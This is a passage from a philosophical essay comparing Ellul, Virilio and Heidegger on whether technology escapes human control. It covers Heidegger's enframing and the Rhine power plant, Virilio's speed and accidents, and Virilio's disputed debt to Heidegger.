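Ellul belonged to the Reformed Church and wrote theology as well as sociology. Virilio converted to Catholicism at 18, just after the war, in the company of worker-priests, who took factory jobs and lived among the workers. He told Armitage that he wanted "something real" and not a religious show. With the architect Claude Parent he designed a church at Nevers shaped like a bunker, to "Christianize" the bunkers he had been photographing on the French coast. But he said that he had no gift for writing about his faith, and that he lived it in everyday life rather than in his theoretical work.

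This is awkward for a theological reading of his books. According to Esselink, Morelli reads Virilio as tracing technology back to the Fall, when people began to move away from God at increasing speed, and explains his dark imagery as a way to make readers look for God's light. Virilio's faith is visible in places. He called himself an "anarcho-Christian" and took from the medieval abbess Hildegard of Bingen the idea that human beings are the end point of the universe, with nothing beyond them. He therefore rejected any plan to improve people by genetic or mechanical means. This is a religious limit on what technology may do to people, and it doesn't explain why machines get faster.

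Ellul used the Bible more openly than Virilio did. He began with Cain, who leaves God's presence in Genesis and builds a city to protect himself. Ellul urged Christians to "put on" Christ instead and so free themselves from the spiritual power of efficiency. In his later ethics he argued for "non-power", which means deliberately doing less than one can. Virilio's remedy, as Morelli presents it, is Sabbath rest, which takes people out of the race. The Sabbath is the easiest of these remedies to turn into law. In 1906, France required employers to give workers a weekly day of rest.

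It is unclear whether Ellul thought any remedy could work. In his last chapter, he wrote of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." Yet in the foreword to the American edition he named three things that could prove his forecast wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a decision by enough people to assert their freedom against technique. In the later essay *Eppur si muove (and yet it moves)*, Morelli hopes for the last two together. Matlack thinks it unjust to call Ellul a doomsayer, given the rest of his writings and his religious commitments. The decision by enough people matters most to the question of control because it requires no miracle. If such a decision is possible, technique is not strictly beyond human control.

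### Is technique only a label?

The main objection to Ellul is that "technique" is a label for countless decisions by managers, officials and customers, who have their own interests and could decide differently. The idea of the one best way is especially open to this objection. Suppose one farm gets 8 tonnes of wheat from a hectare with 10 hours of work, and another gets 5 tonnes from a hectare with 4 hours. The first makes better use of land, while the second makes better use of labour, producing 1.25 tonnes an hour against 0.8. Somebody has to decide what to count before the numbers can be compared, and a farmer with little land will choose differently from one who can't find workers.

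A defender of Ellul can best reply by granting that technique consists of human choices and questioning who is in a position to choose differently. If wages are high and land is cheap, the first farmer can't match the second one's prices, and eventually has to change methods or sell up. Each farmer decides freely, but no farmer alone can stop the second method from taking over. Ellul said he didn't deny individual freedom but was describing a collective pattern in which it doesn't show. Similarly, a market price is more than a label, because buyers and sellers create it but hardly any of them can change it.

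This is a good reply, but it shows only that individuals can't steer technique by themselves. A government can change what pays by taxing fuel or protecting small farms. Ellul would have answered that officials calculate too, and that they leave out whatever they can't put into numbers. Officials often do this, but in 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three widely used insecticides because they harmed bees, although many farmers warned that their harvests would suffer.

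## Heidegger's enframing compared with Virilio's speed

Campaigners for the European ban on three insecticides often defended bees by pointing out how much their pollination was worth to farmers. Someone who argues this way has rejected one technique but still thinks of the bee as a supplier of services, so the ban is less of a victory over efficiency than it looks. Heidegger's subject was this way of thinking, which can persist after any decision about a particular technique. Lewin argues in *Freedom and Destiny in the Philosophy of Technology* that technology for its own sake didn't interest Heidegger. His lifelong question was what it means for anything to be, and he turned to technology because he thought modern people understand everything in technological terms.

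### The power plant on the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger begins with the instrumental view that technology is a means to human ends. He accepts this view as correct, even for jet aircraft and power stations, but thinks a correct statement can miss what matters most about a thing. To find what this one misses, he asks what a means is. A means brings something about, which makes it a kind of cause, so he turns to the four causes that philosophers took from Aristotle. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, the shape of a chalice, the religious rite it is for, and the silversmith who considers how to bring these together. Modern people tend to count only the silversmith's work as a cause. In Heidegger's reading, the Greeks saw all four as ways of letting the chalice come into view, and he concludes that technology is "a way of revealing".

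Heidegger's account is partly plausible, since a silversmith has to see a lump of silver as a possible chalice before she can make one. But this shows only that technology depends on a way of seeing, not that it essentially is one.

Heidegger then argues that modern technology reveals things by making demands on them. A windmill turns when the wind blows, but a mining company digs up coal and stockpiles it so that heat is available on demand. His main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, while the plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure for the turbines, which feed a network of cables. He concedes that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something for the holiday industry to send tour groups to look at.

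Heidegger uses the term "standing reserve" for things that count only as stock available for use. An airliner on the runway is part of the standing reserve because it is there only to guarantee transport. Enframing is the way of revealing in which everything shows up as standing reserve. The German word, *Gestell*, ordinarily means a rack or frame, and Heidegger admits that his use of it is strange. He insists that enframing, unlike turbines and pistons, is not itself technological.

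Heidegger's example of the Rhine is not entirely clear, because the river's power stations mostly use the water as it flows and store little of it, whereas many old watermills had ponds that stored water for working hours. If storage were the test of modern technology, the mill would be the more modern of the two. Connection to a network distinguishes them better. A miller ground the local grain when the stream allowed, but the engineers who run an electricity grid count the Rhine's flow in megawatts, alongside coal and gas, and can replace one with another.

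Heidegger also considers an objection about dates. Modern physics began in the seventeenth century and powered machinery only in the later eighteenth, so it seems odd to say that physics already served technology. He replies that physicists had begun to treat nature as a set of forces they could calculate in advance, so enframing began before the machines. He grants that the chronology is correct but denies that it captures the truth. This protects his theory, but makes it hard to see what historical discovery could count against it.

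### The danger and the saving power

Heidegger argues that people can become stock too, citing ordinary talk of "human resources" or of a clinic's supply of patients. He describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger doesn't think that people ever become mere stock, because they also do the ordering. For him, the worst danger is that this ordering will drive out every other way for things to appear and hide the fact that it is only one way among others, so that nobody would miss the ways that had gone.

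Heidegger responds to this danger with two lines by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, which say that where there is danger, the saving power also grows. He takes them to mean that the rescue has to come from looking into the danger itself, perhaps because anyone who recognises enframing as a way of revealing has already seen that the world could appear differently. He thinks art may help, because the Greeks used one word, *techne*, for both craft and fine art. Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine", for example, is about the same river as the power plant but doesn't present it as a source of water pressure. But Heidegger says nobody can tell whether art can make the world appear differently for a whole age.

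### Does Heidegger think technology is autonomous?

Heidegger calls the machine "completely unautonomous" because it has its place only within the ordering that people carry out. He writes that there is "no demonry of technology" and that enframing is "never a fate that compels". For him, pushing blindly on with technology and cursing it as the devil's work are two forms of the same mistake.

People lack control over how things appear to them. In Heidegger's example, Plato did not cause reality to appear to him in the light of ideas. This view is somewhat plausible. To choose a way of understanding the world, a person would have to compare it with others, which she could do only if she already understood them in some way. So some understanding has to come before any choice. The example of the free Saturday illustrates this lack of control.

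However, the argument doesn't show that people are stuck with the understanding they start from. Someone who takes up birdwatching may become absorbed in a hedge she has ignored for years. Heidegger could say that she has only added the hedge to her stock of leisure activities, but if he gave that answer to every example, his claim would be impossible to disprove.

Heidegger's interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel* sounds more fatalistic. He gave it in September 1966 on condition that it appear only after his death, and the magazine printed it in May 1976. He said that technology in its essence is something people cannot master by themselves, and that "only a god can save us". The qualification "by themselves" repeats a point from *The Turning*, where Heidegger (1962) had written that technology will never be mastered "by a human doing founded merely on itself". In the same essay he asked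 whether people are therefore helplessly delivered over to technology, and answered that the opposite is true. Enframing can't change without human cooperation, and he compared the change to getting over grief, which a mourner can't do just by deciding to but which nobody else can do for her.

The passage Winner quoted, about forces that have moved beyond human will, also looks different in context. It comes from a 1955 speech in which Heidegger advised his listeners to use technical devices but stay free enough to let go of them at any time. He therefore held that neither people nor enframing controls the other.

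These positions are consistent, but they leave people very little to do. Heidegger thought that people could prepare for a change by thinking, which he called "genuine activity". He also held that nobody knows when or how the change will come, so nobody could tell whether the preparation was working. Virilio would have welcomed a treaty that gave the superpowers ten more minutes to decide, but Heidegger had no reason to think it would weaken enframing at all.

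### Two kinds of argument

David Roden argues in *In and Out of Control* that Heidegger and Ellul both hold the substantive view, but that only Ellul gives a naturalistic account, based on ordinary causes in the world, of how technique displaces other values. Heidegger's argument is transcendental, a kind philosophers associate with Kant, and asks what must already be in place for people to experience anything as they do.

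This difference determines how easily facts can count against each thinker's claims. If patients stopped changing surgeons to get the newest operation, Ellul would have to explain why, since his theory depends on people choosing what works best. Facts can also count against Virilio's claims about warning times. They can't easily count against Heidegger's view, because he holds that people can establish a fact only after things have already appeared to them in some way.

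Roden rejects part of Ellul's theory. He accepts that technical development may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, but he sees no reason to think it prescribes any particular values. A technique spreads because people can repeat it in new settings. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, works equally well for an arms dealer and a famine charity. If Roden is right, technical development could escape control without imposing a single outlook on people, so even good evidence that it is uncontrollable would do little to support Heidegger.

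### Distance without nearness

Heidegger and Virilio are most alike when they write about distance. Heidegger opens *The Thing* (1950) by remarking that all distances in time and space are shrinking. Aircraft reach overnight places that once took weeks or months of travel. Radio brings hourly news of things that people would once have heard about years later, or never. A film can show in a minute how a plant germinates and grows. *The Thing* was the first of a group of lectures he gave in Bremen in 1949, as Babette Babich recounts in *Constellating Technology*, and he repeated it in Munich the next year.

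He then claims that none of this brings nearness, because nearness is not a short distance. His example is a jug. A physicist can correctly say that pouring wine into a jug replaces the air inside with a liquid, but this leaves out that the jug is for pouring drinks, that the wine came from soil, rain and sun, and that people share it with guests or offer it to a god. For Heidegger, being near the jug means encountering it as this particular thing and not as a container of a certain volume.

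Virilio's complaint about instant communication sounds similar to Heidegger's. In *Open Sky*, as Kellner summarises it, he warned that people who meet in cyberspace, in a single global time, become detached from their bodies, nature and their communities. Both men denied that a faster connection makes up for what it replaces.

Virilio and Heidegger would expect different things from slower communication. Suppose every video call reached its destination a day late. Virilio should expect travel to regain some of the purpose he thought absolute speed had taken from it. Heidegger wouldn't expect the delay to bring anyone nearer to anything, because he thought a jug on the table could be as remote as a voice on the radio. Ordinary experience counts against Virilio. A mother working abroad who sees her children on a screen every evening would probably say they feel nearer than if she had only letters.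 Heidegger can accept this, since he thought something far away could still be near.

### The bomb and the shipwreck

Heidegger and Virilio disagree much more sharply about catastrophe. In "The Thing", Heidegger said that people stare at what the atom bomb might do and don't notice that the bomb is only the last result of something that happened long ago. He argued that science had already destroyed things as things by treating the jug as a mere container. He repeated the point in 1953, writing that the threat does not come in the first instance from lethal machines. Seeburger takes him to mean that what should concern people most about the bomb has nothing to do with technology, but adds that states should of course refrain from using it.

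Virilio thought that disasters should be studied because a wreck shows what a machine is. In a passage of *Pure War* that Kellner quotes, he said that the riddle of technology "is also the riddle of the accident". The later Heidegger would more likely have considered a wreck a distraction. He told *Der Spiegel* that the uncanny thing was precisely that everything was working.

The younger Heidegger was closer to Virilio. In *Being and Time* (1927), he argued that a carpenter hardly notices her hammer until it breaks, which draws her attention to the tool and to the work it was part of. This is the closest Heidegger comes to Virilio's idea that an accident reveals a technology, but the similarity alone doesn't show that Virilio borrowed the idea from him.

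Accidents do reveal a good deal about a technology. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put the cabin of another in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split. They learned that repeated flights had weakened the metal, a problem no one had understood while the aircraft were landing safely. But a crash reveals little about how air travel changes a coastline now full of hotels. Heidegger's attention to technology that works as intended is more useful for understanding that.

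Heidegger's remark about the bomb has a worse fault. If the bombing of Hiroshima was the late result of an old way of understanding things such as jugs, then the people who chose to destroy the city have almost no role in the explanation. Melman's objection to talk of autonomous technology applies fully here.

### Virilio's debt to Heidegger

The evidence linking Virilio to Heidegger is more direct than the evidence linking him to Ellul. Kellner reports that Virilio cites Heidegger approvingly on technology in *Speed and Politics* and *Pure War*, but also criticises him over Nazism. Virilio, who lived through the war as a child, had reason to distance himself from Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and served as rector of Freiburg University for a year. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Thomson argues that Heidegger opposed the Nazis' biological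 racism but hoped, "vainly, and even megalomaniacally", to remake their revolution in the image of his own philosophy.

Kellner supports his report with page numbers but no quotations, which is enough to show that Virilio knew Heidegger's work but not that he built on it.

Kellner nevertheless calls Virilio "quasi-Heideggerian" for seeing technology as "the enframing demiurge of the modern world". He suggests that Virilio is perhaps a "left-Heideggerian", because Virilio is clearly anti-totalitarian. A demiurge is a god who makes the world, as in Plato's *Timaeus*, and Heidegger denied that technology was any such thing. On this point, Kellner has therefore compared Virilio with a popular picture of Heidegger.

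Armitage adopted the label in 2000 but gave a different reason for it. He pointed to Virilio's doubts about parts of the Enlightenment, which stop short of rejecting reason, and to his hostility to Hegelian and Marxist theories of knowledge. Armitage cites Kellner for the phrase, so his use of it isn't independent evidence that Heidegger influenced Virilio. Neither man's reason for calling Virilio "left" involves standing reserve or ways of revealing, and many people oppose both Marx and dictatorship without being influenced by Heidegger.

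Virilio named Merleau-Ponty and Husserl in describing his own formation, and their influence explains more of his thought than Heidegger's does. Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, and Merleau-Ponty argued that people perceive the world through a body that moves about in it. Virilio called himself a materialist of the body, and Kellner quotes him as saying that "the body is the basis of all my work". His dislike of screens follows easily from this, because someone at a screen sees distant things without moving towards them. Heidegger wrote very little about the body, so he is an unlikely source for Virilio's focus on it.

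Heidegger may still have influenced Virilio indirectly. He had been Husserl's assistant and succeeded him at Freiburg, and Merleau-Ponty had read Heidegger closely. Two writers with the same teachers in their background are likely to sound alike when they discuss nearness, even if neither borrowed from the other.

### Is enframing too general?

Feenberg objects that Heidegger's theory is so abstract that it gives no way to distinguish electricity from atom bombs, or farming methods from the Holocaust. Heidegger's own words give this objection damning support. In the 1953 lecture, he says only that agriculture has become "the mechanized food industry". In the version he gave in Bremen in 1949, he went on to call this "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers.

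Heidegger answered this, in a way, by writing that enframing is not a general kind that includes machines, as "tree" includes oaks and birches. A steam turbine and a radio transmitter are therefore not examples of it. Thomson clarifies this by describing technology, as Heidegger understood it, as "an historical mode of ontological disclosure", which is roughly the way everything makes sense to people in a certain age. Thomson uses the idea to discuss nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and generative AI together. On this reading, Feenberg is wrong to fault the theory for not distinguishing between technologies, just as it would be wrong to fault English grammar for not distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

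The reply answers the charge that enframing is a badly drawn category. It doesn't defend Heidegger's 1949 sentence, because no grammarian would conclude that a truth and a lie are in essence the same because they share a grammar. It also means that the theory can't help a parliament decide whether to allow a dam or a nuclear plant, since both would treat nature as a source of power.

Virilio does better here, at least when he writes about vehicles. A shipwreck and a nuclear meltdown differ in how far the harm reaches and how long it lasts, and people can use those differences to decide which risks to accept. But he sometimes generalised beyond particular machines. In a 1995 conversation with the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, which Kellner criticises, Virilio spoke of an "information bomb" and compared its effects to fallout and radiation. The comparison obscures the kind of difference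 that his method should have brought out. People can change leaked passwords within the hour, but parts of the land around Chernobyl will be unsafe to farm for generations.
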